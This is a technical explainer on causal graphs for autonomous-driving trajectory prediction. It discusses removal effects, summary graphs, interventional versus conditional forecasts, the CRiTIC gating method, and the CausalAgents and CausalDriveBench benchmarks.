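Two pedestrians stand on a crossing in front of a car. If one of them vanished, the car would still wait for the other, so each has a removal effect of zero. If both vanished, the car would drive off. A graph built by removing one agent at a time would have no arrow from either pedestrian to the car, although the pedestrians are the only reason it is waiting. The controlled direct effect correctly gives both an arrow, because when either pedestrian is held absent, the presence of the other decides whether the car waits.

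Removing road users one at a time can also exaggerate their combined influence. Suppose a lorry has stopped in B's lane and a car is coming the other way, so B has to wait behind the lorry. B could drive around the lorry if the car weren't there, and straight on if the lorry weren't. Each therefore has a large removal effect, and the two effects add up to roughly twice the effect of removing both.

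Testing every combination of removals is impractical in a crowded scene, since 32 surrounding agents give more than four billion possible sets to remove. Rahimi and colleagues therefore concentrate on removing one agent at a time, although in their simulations the target often changed its behaviour when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed together.

### One scene, a general rule and the order of events

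A learned graph usually describes one scene, whereas "drivers slow down for pedestrians who are about to cross" is a general rule. *Studying asphyxiation in the lab*, a paper on forensic medicine, makes a similar distinction between actual causation, where something did cause an effect, and potential causation, where it can. Potential causation depends on the range over which the cause varies and on the background conditions. A follower may ignore a lead car that slows from 20 to 19.9 metres per second but brake hard for one that stops. The rule about pedestrians can be true even if the arrow is wrong for a particular scene, perhaps because the driver never saw the pedestrian. Since each scene happens only once, evidence for its arrows has to come largely from other, relevantly similar scenes.

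Even a graph of one scene can leave out when things happened. *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs* (Ferreira and Assaad, 2023) compares the summary graph, which has one node per agent, with the full-time graph, which has a node for each agent at each moment. Each full-time graph has one summary graph, which many other full-time graphs can share. In a summary graph, the arrow from a lead car to its follower is the same whether the following driver reacts after half a second or two seconds, though that difference may decide whether the cars collide.

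A route through a summary graph may also suggest an effect that never occurred. Suppose a van holds up a cyclist in the first three seconds of a scene, and a pedestrian makes the van stop in the last three. The summary graph contains a route from the pedestrian through the van to the cyclist, although the pedestrian appeared too late to affect the cyclist. Ferreira and Assaad exclude such cases by assuming that causal mechanisms stay the same over time, but in traffic they often change.

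Ferreira and Assaad work out exactly when an analyst can recover a direct effect from a summary graph, assuming a linear system without hidden common causes. Their main result concerns loops. Say cars B and C are merging side by side behind A, and both drivers watch A while also reacting to each other. To estimate A's direct effect on B, an analyst should hold C fixed if C passed A's influence on to B, but not if C was responding to B, because holding an effect of B fixed would distort the estimate. With slow sampling, either reaction could fall within a single time step, and the summary graph doesn't show which one did, so the analyst can't recover the direct effect.

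*Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (2023) proves that total effects are always recoverable from a slightly more detailed graph that separates same-instant influences from delayed ones, again assuming there are no hidden common causes.

### Observing a path and setting it

A forecaster can treat A's future path as something it has observed or as something it sets. Conditional behaviour prediction, the approach of Tolstaya and colleagues, treats the path as observed. Besides their symmetric interaction score, they measure the influence of one particular path $a$ on agent B by

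$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(b \mid a)\,\big\|\,p(b)\,\big]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast for B shifts when A's path becomes known. If A changes lanes in front of B, the value is high because B has to slow down. Like the interaction score, it can also be high when A follows B.

To see how observing and setting differ, let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the two agents' moves at step $t$, and let $h$ be the recorded scene so far. Suppose that the agents choose their moves independently within each step, given everything that came before, and that no hidden common cause affects them. Then

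$$p(b \mid do(a), h) = \prod_t p(b_t \mid a_{<t}, b_{<t}, h)$$

$$p(b \mid a, h) = \frac{1}{p(a \mid h)} \prod_t p(b_t \mid a_{<t}, b_{<t}, h)\; p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, b_{<t}, h)$$

Unlike a forecast under intervention, the conditional forecast includes as a factor the probability that A would make each move given what B had done so far. This gives more weight to futures in which B's behaviour makes A's path more likely. An intervention removes the factor because it sets A's path independently of B.

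*MotionLM* describes a case in which this could cause a crash. An automated vehicle waiting behind another car is evaluating whether to drive forward. Suppose the lead car moves off in the next second with probability 0.5, and the vehicle behind normally follows a second later only if the lead car has gone. Given that the vehicle behind moves, the probability that the lead car has already gone is 1. If the automated vehicle moves regardless, that probability is still 0.5, and half the time it drives into the car in front.

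The forecasting model MotionLM avoids this by generating paths in half-second steps, as a language model generates text word by word. At each step it picks one of 169 small movements for every agent, using only the movements made so far. To forecast how other agents would react to a plan, its developers at Waymo fix one agent's movements and let the model generate everyone else's. They call this a temporally causal rollout. Agents can't react to each other within a step. The developers consider this realistic because drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

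They compared these rollouts with a version of the model that received the fixed agent's entire future path in advance:

| Information about the other agent's future | minADE (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.607 |
| Its movements up to each step | 0.600 |
| Its whole path in advance | 0.590 |

The version with the whole path was the most accurate, but its developers attribute most of the extra gain to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. Tang and colleagues ran into the same problem with accuracy scores when they tested Trajectron++.

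Predicting events in order doesn't remove hidden common causes. MotionLM makes no claim to model causal relationships, because recordings alone cannot rule out such causes. In the earlier roadworks example, if the first car's acceleration is set to 2, a perfectly trained step-by-step model would still forecast 1.6 for the second car instead of 0, because both drivers respond to a worker the cameras don't record.

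Models also differ in what they hold fixed about A. *Conditional Goal-oriented Trajectory Prediction for Interacting Vehicles with Vectorized Representation* (2022) conditions first on A's possible goals, which leaves A's exact path open. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a step-by-step simulation could let the automated vehicle revise its plan as others react, although they kept its path fixed in their experiments. If nobody makes room for a merge, a vehicle with a fixed path keeps merging, while one that can revise its plan gives up. The model may predict a collision in the first case and a short delay in the second, so a planner's designers need to know which assumption a forecast is based on.

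### Definitions in CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* is a recent attempt to make these choices explicit. For each nuScenes scene, its annotators draw a graph of what affects the recording vehicle and define the arrows by the intervention $do(X = \text{absent})$. An entity X is active if its absence throughout the last two seconds would have changed the vehicle's present speed, acceleration or change of heading. The benchmark also distinguishes influences that still hold from those that have already had their effect. A lead car that the vehicle is following is a sustaining influence, because removing it now would change what the vehicle does next. A green light that the vehicle has just driven through is a triggering influence.

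An entity is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second through its own action. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb and facing the road is dormant, but a parked car whose door might open is not. Anything visible that is neither active nor dormant is a distractor. The dormant category includes some potential influences that a graph of actual effects would leave out.

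These labels also depend on what the vehicle is trying to do. A car to its left may be dormant when the instruction is to drive straight on but active when the instruction is to change lanes to the left. The same positions and speeds can require different graphs, and a model that receives only the recorded paths would have to guess which graph is correct.

A two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. If two cars brake together for something out of view, annotators can link them with this arrow and name the suspected cause, such as an unseen hazard ahead. The benchmark's software passes the effects of an intervention along one-way arrows only, so removing one of the two cars correctly leaves the other one braking.

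The scheme handles redundant causes less well. Taken literally, the definition of "active" excludes both pedestrians on the crossing, because removing either one alone would not change the behaviour. The benchmark covers redundancy in its questions. Some are about whether one entity alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour, and others are about whether removing that entity would have changed anything, given the other causes present.

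The labels are not easy to assign, even with explicit definitions. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, drafted the graphs from camera images and positions, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid ones. About 90% of the corrections changed an entity's causal status, most often from a cause to a distractor. The reviewers had no recording of the same drive without the entity, so their corrections are also judgements about what the driver would have done.

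## How a driving model learns a graph of influence

The annotators behind *CausalDriveBench* could judge which road users in a scene mattered to the driver. A forecasting model that learns its own graph usually has no such labels, only recorded paths, and training keeps an arrow in the graph if it helps predict those paths. The basic method comes from work on simulated physics. Löwe and colleagues interpreted it causally, and Ahmadi and colleagues adapted it to traffic in CRiTIC.

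### From invisible springs to causal discovery

In *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) simulated moving particles, connected some pairs with invisible springs, and trained a neural network to find the springs from the particles' paths alone. The network's encoder reads the paths and outputs, for each pair of particles, the probability that a link exists. Its decoder then predicts how the particles will move, passing information only along the links the encoder proposed. If the encoder misses a real spring, the decoder's predictions for both particles get worse, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the error. With five particles, the network classified 99.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 52% for a method that looked for correlated paths.

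A decoder can also learn to ignore the links. Over one short step, assuming that a particle keeps its current velocity works almost as well as accounting for the springs. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained the decoder to predict ten steps in a row, so that the errors from ignoring the springs would build up.

Even so, accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct graph. In another simulation, each pair of charged particles either attracted or repelled each other. The network identified only 82.6% of these relations correctly, but its one-step prediction error was 0.00105, compared with 0.00104 for a decoder that had the true graph. Over 20 steps, the errors were 0.0071 and 0.0057, respectively. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles exert only weak forces on each other, so misidentifying their relation reduces accuracy only slightly.

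They also applied the method to recordings of a person walking, with 31 joints as the moving objects. One type of learned link mostly connected a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. These links predicted the motion better than the skeleton's own connections did. But the links between hands look more like predictive dependence than causal influence, because the gait coordinates the swing of both hands, and holding one still would probably not stop the other.

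Löwe and colleagues turned this design into a method for causal discovery, with arrows that can run in one direction only. Earlier neural methods for Granger causality fitted a new model to every recording and read the graph from its weights. That would hardly work for a Waymo scene, which has about 11 past positions per agent. Löwe and colleagues instead train one encoder on many recordings and apply it to new ones without refitting, which is why they call the method amortized. It relies on the assumption that

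$$x_s^{t+1} = g(x_s^{\le t}, \mathcal{G}_s) + \varepsilon_s^{t+1}$$

Here $x_s^t$ is the state of all the agents in scene $s$ at time $t$, $\mathcal{G}_s$ is the graph for that scene, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. The graph can differ from scene to scene, but the rule $g$, which describes how connected agents affect each other, is always the same. With $f_\phi$ as the encoder and $f_\theta$ as the decoder, training minimises

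$$\sum_s \Big[\sum_t \ell\big(x_s^{t+1},\, f_\theta(x_s^{\le t}, f_\phi(x_s))\big) + r(f_\phi(x_s))\Big]$$

The term $\ell$ measures the error in predicting the next step, and $r$ can penalise graphs with many arrows.

If there is no arrow from agent $i$ to agent $j$, the decoder always sets the message from $i$ to $j$ to zero. Löwe and colleagues use this to prove that $i$'s past doesn't affect the decoder's prediction for $j$. If training also succeeds perfectly, in a setting without noise, the learned arrows match the true Granger-causal ones. The Granger-causal arrows match the causal ones if the data include all relevant variables and no effect is instantaneous.

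The proof is about the decoder and takes the graph as given. But the encoder reads every agent's path, so a change in $i$'s path could still alter the prediction for $j$ by making the encoder add or drop an arrow from a third agent.

Using a single rule for every scene is a strong assumption because drivers vary more than springs do. If the learned rule describes a typical follower and a driver reacts unusually late and gently, the model may predict that driver's motion better without an arrow from the car ahead.

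In simulations of coupled oscillators, the method ranked a true arrow above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 65% for linear Granger causality. It was less accurate when the recorded positions contained errors, and when the standard deviation of the errors reached a third of that of the data, it did only about as well as older methods had on clean data. Löwe and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumptions about shared dynamics and fixed arrows in practice, and they leave open when the method is guaranteed to find the right graph.

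### CRiTIC, from recorded paths to arrows

CRiTIC has the same two parts. A causal discovery network infers the graph, and a slightly modified version of an existing forecasting model, MTR, uses it to predict the future. In the method of Löwe and colleagues, the encoder reads whole training recordings, including the steps that the decoder has to predict. CRiTIC's discovery network receives only the past, because future data isn't available to a vehicle on the road.

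CRiTIC first turns each agent's past into a vector without using the other agents' paths. If a car's vector already contained information about its neighbours, blocking a neighbour later would not remove that information. Each vector also includes a summary of the map.

The discovery network then passes messages between the agents. It computes a message for every pair of agents from their two vectors, adds up the messages that each agent receives, and updates that agent's vector with the sum. It then uses the updated vectors to score each possible arrow. The score for an arrow from a cyclist to a car can therefore depend on a lorry standing between them.

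An arrow either exists or it doesn't, but neural networks learn through small adjustments, which a yes-or-no choice doesn't allow. During training, CRiTIC therefore replaces each arrow with a random number between 0 and 1:

$$e = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log \alpha + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\lambda}\right)$$

$U$ is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ represents the odds that the network assigns to the arrow, and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. With $\alpha = 4$, the edge weight $e$ is above 0.5 four times out of five. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a draw of $U = 0.5$ gives 0.94 and a draw of $U = 0.1$ gives 0.16. Lower temperatures push the weights closer to 0 or 1. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\log(1-U)$. This is probably a misprint, because it would make the random part always negative.)

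Without further pressure, the network could simply connect everyone to everyone. Ahmadi and colleagues add a penalty that compares the probability $q$ of an arrow with a low target probability $p$, which they fix in advance:

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If $p = 0.1$, the penalty is 0 at $q = 0.1$, 0.51 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.76 at $q = 0.9$. It limits the number of arrows but does not depend on which agents they connect.

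As an auxiliary task, CRiTIC also learns to reconstruct missing parts of the recorded past. It divides each agent's 1.1 seconds of history into three chunks, hides some of them at random, and trains a small network to fill them in from the rest. Information can flow only along the learned arrows, or from an agent to itself, and never from a later chunk to an earlier one. Ahmadi and colleagues chose this task to match the definition of Granger causality, but the match is loose because Granger causality uses only the past, whereas here one agent's chunk can help reconstruct another agent's chunk from the same third of a second. Drivers rarely react that quickly, so two cars that change speed within the same chunk are more likely to be responding to something else than to each other.

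### The gate

MTR combines information from different agents by attention. CRiTIC multiplies each attention weight by the corresponding edge weight and fills in the missing part with random noise. For one target agent, the result is

$$\sum_j w_j a_j v_j + \beta \sum_j w_j (1 - a_j)\, n_j$$

where $w_j$ is the attention weight on agent $j$, $a_j$ is the weight of the arrow from $j$ to the target, $v_j$ is $j$'s value, $n_j$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise.

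Suppose the target is car B, which is following car A while car C drives in the next lane. In a real model each value is a long vector, but in this example each is a single number, and a negative number is evidence that B will slow down.

| Agent | Attention weight | Edge weight | Value | Contribution | Weight on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B itself | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
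| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Without the gate, the contributions would be 0.10, −0.30 and 0.20, which add up to zero. With it, they add up to −0.15, so the evidence from A outweighs the rest. If $\beta = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from C. The formula also normalises the values, which keeps the model from making the noise negligible by making the values very large.

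Training can reduce the noise by strengthening C's arrow, if C is useful enough to justify the penalty. It can also lower the attention weight on C. If that weight is close to zero, the presence of C's arrow makes almost no difference to B's forecast, so an arrow in the learned graph doesn't prove that the model uses the agent much.

After training, Ahmadi and colleagues set the noise to zero and keep only arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the arrow from A counts fully, the one from C disappears, and the result is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The remaining attention weights add up to 0.8 because the formula doesn't rescale them. A threshold of 0.05 would keep both arrows and 0.95 would keep neither, so the same trained network can produce three different graphs of this scene. Training doesn't determine which is right. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend choosing the edge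 share, the fraction of possible arrows that the graph keeps, through a safety analysis, which they leave to others.

Information about agent C can reach agent B even without an arrow from C to B. The gate operates in an encoder with six layers of attention, so if there are arrows from C to A and from A to B, the information can pass through A.

### What the training rewards

CRiTIC's training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The main one rewards forecasts close to the path the target agent actually took. A second, which comes with MTR, rewards an additional, simpler forecast of the agents' futures. The reconstruction loss rewards arrows that help fill in hidden parts of the past, and the fourth loss is the penalty on arrows. The recordings show ordinary traffic in which nobody set an agent's behaviour from outside, so none of these losses measures a forecast against the outcome of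 an intervention. Together they favour agents that are useful for prediction when the model can use only a few.

This kind of restriction is called an information bottleneck, and Jost and colleagues describe CRiTIC in those terms. The gate was inspired by *Ignorance is Bliss*, in which Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023) trained models to pass on as little of their input as possible while keeping a task solvable. They found that controllers trained this way were considerably more robust to irrelevant visual features.

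Ahmadi and colleagues expect the bottleneck to select causes. They argue that few agents in a scene causally affect one another, so a model with limited capacity can best reduce its loss by using that capacity for the agents that do. This is plausible when the recordings are good. In the earlier queue of three cars, B's past improves the forecast for C more than A's does. With room for only one arrow, the model would therefore learn the one from B, the car that C's driver is responding to.

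The argument can fail even when every relevant agent is in the data. Suppose a pedestrian's movements affect car X after one step and car Y after two, and neither car affects the other. The movements are independent from step to step with variance 1, and each driver's noise has variance 0.25. The pedestrian is half-hidden behind a parked van, so the recorded movements contain an error with variance 1.

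| Information for forecasting Y, besides its own past | Error variance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| Pedestrian | 0.75 |
| Car X | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.42 |

Car X is the better predictor because its driver had a clear view of the pedestrian. If the graph could have only one arrow, training would keep the one from X, even though X is not the cause. Adding the pedestrian would then reduce the error variance by only 0.03, which may be too little to offset the penalty for another arrow. A tighter limit on arrows can therefore remove the true cause and keep an agent that only reacts to it. If the pedestrian were recorded exactly, the error variance with the pedestrian alone would be 0.25, and training would keep the pedestrian's arrow instead.

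The CRiTIC paper defines Granger causality in its pairwise form. The training is closer to the multivariate form, because all the selected agents contribute to the forecast together, and an agent that only repeats information from the others adds little. Unlike either form, the training also penalizes each arrow in the graph. It can therefore drop a real influence that is weak or rarely appears in the recordings, because including it improves the forecast by less than the penalty.

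Ahmadi and colleagues plan to address confounders, or hidden common causes, in future work and to include road elements in the graph. At present the map is part of each agent's vector, so the model can take a red light into account, but the graph has no node for the light. If two cars stop for it, the graph can represent the connection only with arrows between the cars. Their experiments use human labels and deleted agents to test how the model responds to changes in its input.

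### Graphs of variables

Other driving models use graphs whose nodes are variables such as speed or the gap to the car ahead. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) studies imitation learning, which trains a driving program to copy an expert. Such programs tend to stay put after stopping, and they hit other cars. Samsami and colleagues compressed an overhead image of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables, tested whether each one Granger-causes the expert's speed, and kept the two that passed.

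To interpret these two variables, Samsami and colleagues changed each one and looked at the resulting images. One mainly moved the cars in front and behind, and the other changed the number of cars in front. Cars in front are a sensible cause of a driver's speed. But the method assumes that the data include everything that influences speed, and they left out traffic lights. They reasoned that in their busy simulated towns there was usually a car in front near a light. The light is then a common cause of both cars' stopping, so the strength of the arrow from the car in front may partly reflect the light's influence.

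In the simulated town used for training, their program failed 20% of its driving tasks by getting stuck or hitting a car, while the better of two earlier programs failed 65%. A version that used all 128 variables failed 22%, so most of the improvement didn't come from selecting causes. Selection helped more when they adapted both versions to a new town with only 100 samples. There, the version that selected causes failed 29% of its tasks, compared with 38% for the version that used all the variables.

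*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with expert knowledge. Its graph has 47 variables, including speeds, gaps and traffic density, plus the manoeuvre to predict: a left lane change, a right lane change or neither. Experts first ruled out arrows that pointed in impossible directions. For example, a future lane change can't cause the present traffic density, and the time to collision can't cause the gap from which it is calculated. An algorithm then learned the remaining arrows from drone recordings of German motorways.

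Manzour and colleagues use the learned model to calculate the effects of interventions, such as

$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = x')) - P(Y = y \mid do(X = x))$$

These are interventions on the model, and their results are only as reliable as the graph. Changing the time to collision with the car ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised the probability of a lane change by 0.45, which fits common sense. The largest effect that Manzour and colleagues checked for stability was an increase of 0.50, from changing the target car's own sideways speed from "centered" to "moving right". But a car moving sideways has often already begun to change lanes, so the motion is better described as the start of the manoeuvre than as a reason for it. When they trained the model on the period before any sideways motion, the effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell to between 0.07 and 0.09.

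Manzour and colleagues also checked whether the estimated effects stayed stable when they added a randomly generated variable as an extra common cause. The effects hardly changed, but a random variable can't represent a hazard that really affected several drivers. They say they do not claim "definitive real-world causality".

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Beyond Patterns*, a paper at the AI conference IJCAI, writing that their approach enables the identification of "genuine causal links". Their graph has four nodes: the target agent's past, its future, the surrounding agents and the map. They drew the arrows themselves, so the model doesn't discover which agent influences which.

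They treat the map as a common cause of the agents' past and future movements, and try to remove its influence with backdoor adjustment. Normally this means comparing cases that share the same value of the common cause, then averaging the results according to how common each value is. Wang and colleagues generate $n$ variants of the scene's encoded map with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, and average over them with equal weights:

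$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(X, S = s_i, T)$$

$X$ is the target's past, $S$ is the map, and $T$ is the data on surrounding agents. Equal weights are correct only if each variant represents an equally common kind of road, which the paper assumes without checking. The method then replaces the target's past with zeros, runs the forecast again, and uses the difference between the two forecasts. The paper calls this a counterfactual, but the difference shows how much the model relies on the target's past and gives no evidence of how a driver would have acted after a different past.

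The evidence for the claim is mostly predictive accuracy. On nuScenes, the model's minADE over five candidate paths was 1.17 metres, compared with 1.18 for the next best model. It also did better than its competitors when Wang and colleagues added noise or deleted up to 40% of the frames, and performed well when they trained it in one district and tested it in others. Without the causal components, its error rose to 1.59 metres, but that version also had a simpler decoder and lacked a module for combining information about the agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal components. None of the tests compared the model's causal links with known ones.

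*Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026) uses a related technique, applying optimisation methods from causal discovery to learn how traffic conditions spread through a road network. It describes the result more modestly, as "structural dependency discovery" rather than strict causal identification.

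## Testing models by deleting agents labelled irrelevant

Recordings of ordinary traffic don't show which agents influenced which, so checking a model's use of other agents requires an outside standard. Roelofs and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. They asked people to mark the agents that mattered to a driver, deleted the unmarked ones from a model's input, and measured how much its forecast changed. If an agent had no effect on the driver, the driver would have taken the same path without it, so a good forecast shouldn't change when that agent is deleted. Their benchmark, CausalAgents, came out in 2022, and a version of the paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. Waymo distributes the labels with its motion dataset.

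### Choosing the causal agents

The labellers watched 20-second segments of the Waymo validation data and listed every car, cyclist or pedestrian that was causal to the recording vehicle at any point. Their instructions defined a causal agent as one whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. This includes agents that did nothing, if a driver would have allowed for something they were likely to do. A pedestrian who might step off the kerb therefore gets the same label as one already on the crossing, whereas *CausalDriveBench* would class the first as dormant and the second as active.

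At least five people labelled each scene, and an agent counts as causal if any one of them listed it. Most causal agents got votes from all five people, but 24% got only one. Roelofs and colleagues preferred this generous rule because if they deleted an agent that had affected the driver, the recorded path would no longer be the right answer, whereas keeping an irrelevant agent only makes the test a little easier.

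Suppose each labeller overlooks a real influence 20% of the time, independently of the others. All five then miss it with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But if each labeller also has a 1% chance of listing any given irrelevant agent, at least one will list it 4.9% of the time, adding about two false labels in a scene with 40 irrelevant agents. The rule should therefore leave very few real influences unmarked, but mark some irrelevant agents. The labellers' mistakes weren't independent, however, because they all saw the same recording and nobody expected them to follow chains of influence, such as the one through the queue of cars described earlier.

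On average, 13% of the agents in a scene are causal. They are about 28 metres from the recording vehicle, compared with 49 metres for agents in general. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, perhaps because they share the road with the vehicle, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

The file format for the labels defines a causal agent slightly differently, as one "whose modification" would change the vehicle's path. In the earlier example of two cars at the same speed, a driver might not react if the car ahead disappeared but might react if it braked. The labellers' instructions refer mainly to an agent's presence, so their labels are closer to a yes-or-no version of the removal effect.

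### Four deletions and one measure

The Waymo data have a flag for each agent at each moment that tells a model whether the measurement is valid. To delete an agent, Roelofs and colleagues set its flag to invalid throughout. They made four altered copies of the validation data this way:

- one without any of the non-causal agents
- one without a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents
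- one without stationary agents, meaning those that moved less than about 0.1 metres, whatever their label
- one without the causal agents

In a scene with 5 causal agents and 33 others, the four deletions would remove all 33 non-causal agents, 5 of the non-causal agents, all the stationary agents, or all 5 causal agents. Roelofs and colleagues recommend the two deletions of non-causal agents as benchmarks and use the other two for comparison.

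If $m_i$ is the minADE for scene $i$ with everyone present and $m'_i$ is the minADE after the deletion, the benchmark's main measure is

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert m'_i - m_i\rvert$$

If the error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average error stays at 0.45, but the average absolute change is 0.2. Roelofs and colleagues chose the absolute change because errors fell in so many scenes that an ordinary average would have hidden much of the models' sensitivity.

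They tested six versions of three forecasting models: MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Wayformer. Deleting all the non-causal agents produced an average absolute change equal to 25–38% of the original error. It would be easy to read this as a loss of accuracy of that size, but the average error rose by only 2–8%. The averages over all six versions were:

| Agents deleted | Average absolute change (metres) | Change in average error (metres) |
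|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.145 | +0.042 |
| All non-causal | 0.131 | +0.021 |
| Stationary | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Non-causal, matched in number | 0.051 | +0.003 |

Deleting the stationary agents changed the forecasts noticeably but made them no worse on average. The absolute change therefore measures how sensitive a model is, and a sensitive model isn't necessarily wrong. It also doesn't show how unevenly the effect is spread. In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight.

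To catch changes that minADE misses, Roelofs and colleagues also drew all six candidate paths on a grid of half-metre squares before and after each deletion and measured how much the two drawings overlapped. This measure does not account for speed, so braking earlier in the same lane may barely change the overlap. By this measure too, the matched non-causal deletion had the least effect.

### When deleting a cause improves the forecast

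With MultiPath++, the error fell in 43.0% of scenes after the experimenters deleted all the non-causal agents, and in 42.7% after they deleted the causal ones. The second figure is surprising. If a car stopped for a pedestrian and the experimenters deleted the pedestrian, a perfect model would predict that the car would drive on. Its error would rise because the benchmark still compares the forecast with the path the driver actually took.

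Several things could make the error fall instead. Some causal agents could have acted but didn't, so deleting a pedestrian who never stepped out could keep a model from predicting a stop that never happened. The car's recent motion may also show it braking, which would let a model predict the stop without the pedestrian. And some of the models' reactions to other agents are probably mistaken.

Deleting an agent from a forecasting model's input is different from removing the agent from the scene. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, argue that dropping an agent from the input should ideally have the same effect as if the agent had never been there. But if a cyclist swerves around a pedestrian before the forecast begins, deleting the pedestrian leaves the swerve in the input. An intervention that kept the pedestrian away would have changed the cyclist's path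 as well.

Jost and colleagues repeated the test with two newer models. For MTR, which CRiTIC builds on, the absolute change was 62% of the original error when they deleted causal agents and 13% when they deleted non-causal ones. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. Both models separate the two groups much more clearly than the 2022 models did.

The models are less good at using the causal agents to improve their forecasts. When Jost and colleagues estimated how much each agent contributed to MTR's accuracy, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to help, and many made the forecast worse. For non-causal agents, the pattern across five separately trained copies of MTR was close to random. A model can therefore react strongly to an agent that matters to the driver, but in a way that makes its forecast worse.

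### Four explanations for the sensitivity

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four reasons why forecasts change when irrelevant agents disappear.

One explanation is overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data, such as a link between a turn and the number of cars in a distant car park. MultiPath++ became more sensitive to the deletions when it was trained far beyond the point where it stopped improving on new scenes. In one scene, its most likely forecast slowed down after the deletion, although the road had become emptier. More training data reduced the sensitivity. For one version of MultiPath++, the absolute change in error was 37% of the original error with a tenth of the data, compared with 25% with the full set.

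Another possible explanation is that the altered scenes are unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting more agents changed the forecasts more. That fits this explanation, but it would also happen if the model relied a little on each agent.

Models may also use other agents as a substitute for the map. After one deletion, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road, even though the model still had a map. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, so the cars' positions can help predict a path even if they didn't influence the driver's choice of route. Such dependence would be predictive, and a causal graph should leave it out.

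The last explanation is that deleting an agent can change which manoeuvres the six candidate paths cover. Training rewards a model for getting one of the six close to the actual path, and doesn't require them to cover every plausible manoeuvre. A deletion might therefore replace the only right turn with another speed for going straight. If the driver then turns right, a small change inside the model causes a large change in the score.

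Training on scenes with missing agents reduced the problem, but didn't show why. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary agents during training, the average absolute change for one version of MultiPath++ fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its ordinary error fell from 0.900 to 0.819. The model may have stopped relying on parked cars, or it may have got used to emptier scenes. In a separate experiment, dropping agents that the labellers had judged non-causal reduced the absolute change only from 0.150 to 0.138.

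### Influence that the labels miss

Rahimi and colleagues raise two objections to the benchmark, one of which is that its labels leave out indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, and the second pedestrian then gets in the way of the target agent. Labellers would probably mark only the second pedestrian, although the target would not have slowed down if the elderly pedestrian had been absent.

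This matters even for a perfect forecaster. In the earlier queue of three cars, A's present acceleration improves a two-step forecast for C. If C were the recording vehicle, labellers following their instructions would mark B but not A. Deleting A would then change the best possible forecast, and the benchmark would score that change as an error. The objection is weaker once B has reacted, because B's recorded motion then contains much of the information that A's would add.

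Their other objection is that the labellers judged agents one at a time, while the main test removes all the unmarked agents together. Roelofs and colleagues were aware of part of this problem, and mention two pedestrians blocking a car as a reason to prefer human labels over a program that deletes one agent at a time. Most people would surely mark both pedestrians. The problem is more likely to arise with agents that each have little effect. A driver might pass one parked car without changing course, but keep further left along a street with twenty of them. If labellers left all twenty unmarked, deleting them should change the forecast.

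In both cases, the test would penalise a model that responds correctly and favour one that ignores other agents. How often this happens in the Waymo data is unknown. In simulated scenes, Rahimi and colleagues found that recent models reacted very little to the removal of a single irrelevant agent.

The labels also cover influence in only one direction, towards the recording vehicle. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) use them to help choose which agents to examine when scoring learned traffic simulators, models that generate the motion of everyone in a scene. They forced the recording vehicle to follow its real path and checked how realistically a simulator called TrafficBots moved the others. In one scene, the vehicle stopped as a traffic light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. The simulator's realism score shifted by 0.042 for the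 causal agents and by 0.025 for the agents in the standard evaluation. Schofield and colleagues explain the difference by saying that causal relationships between road users usually run both ways. That seems reasonable for two cars negotiating a merge, but a car ahead can influence the recording vehicle even if the driver ahead never looks in the mirror.

### Emptier scenes and closer agents

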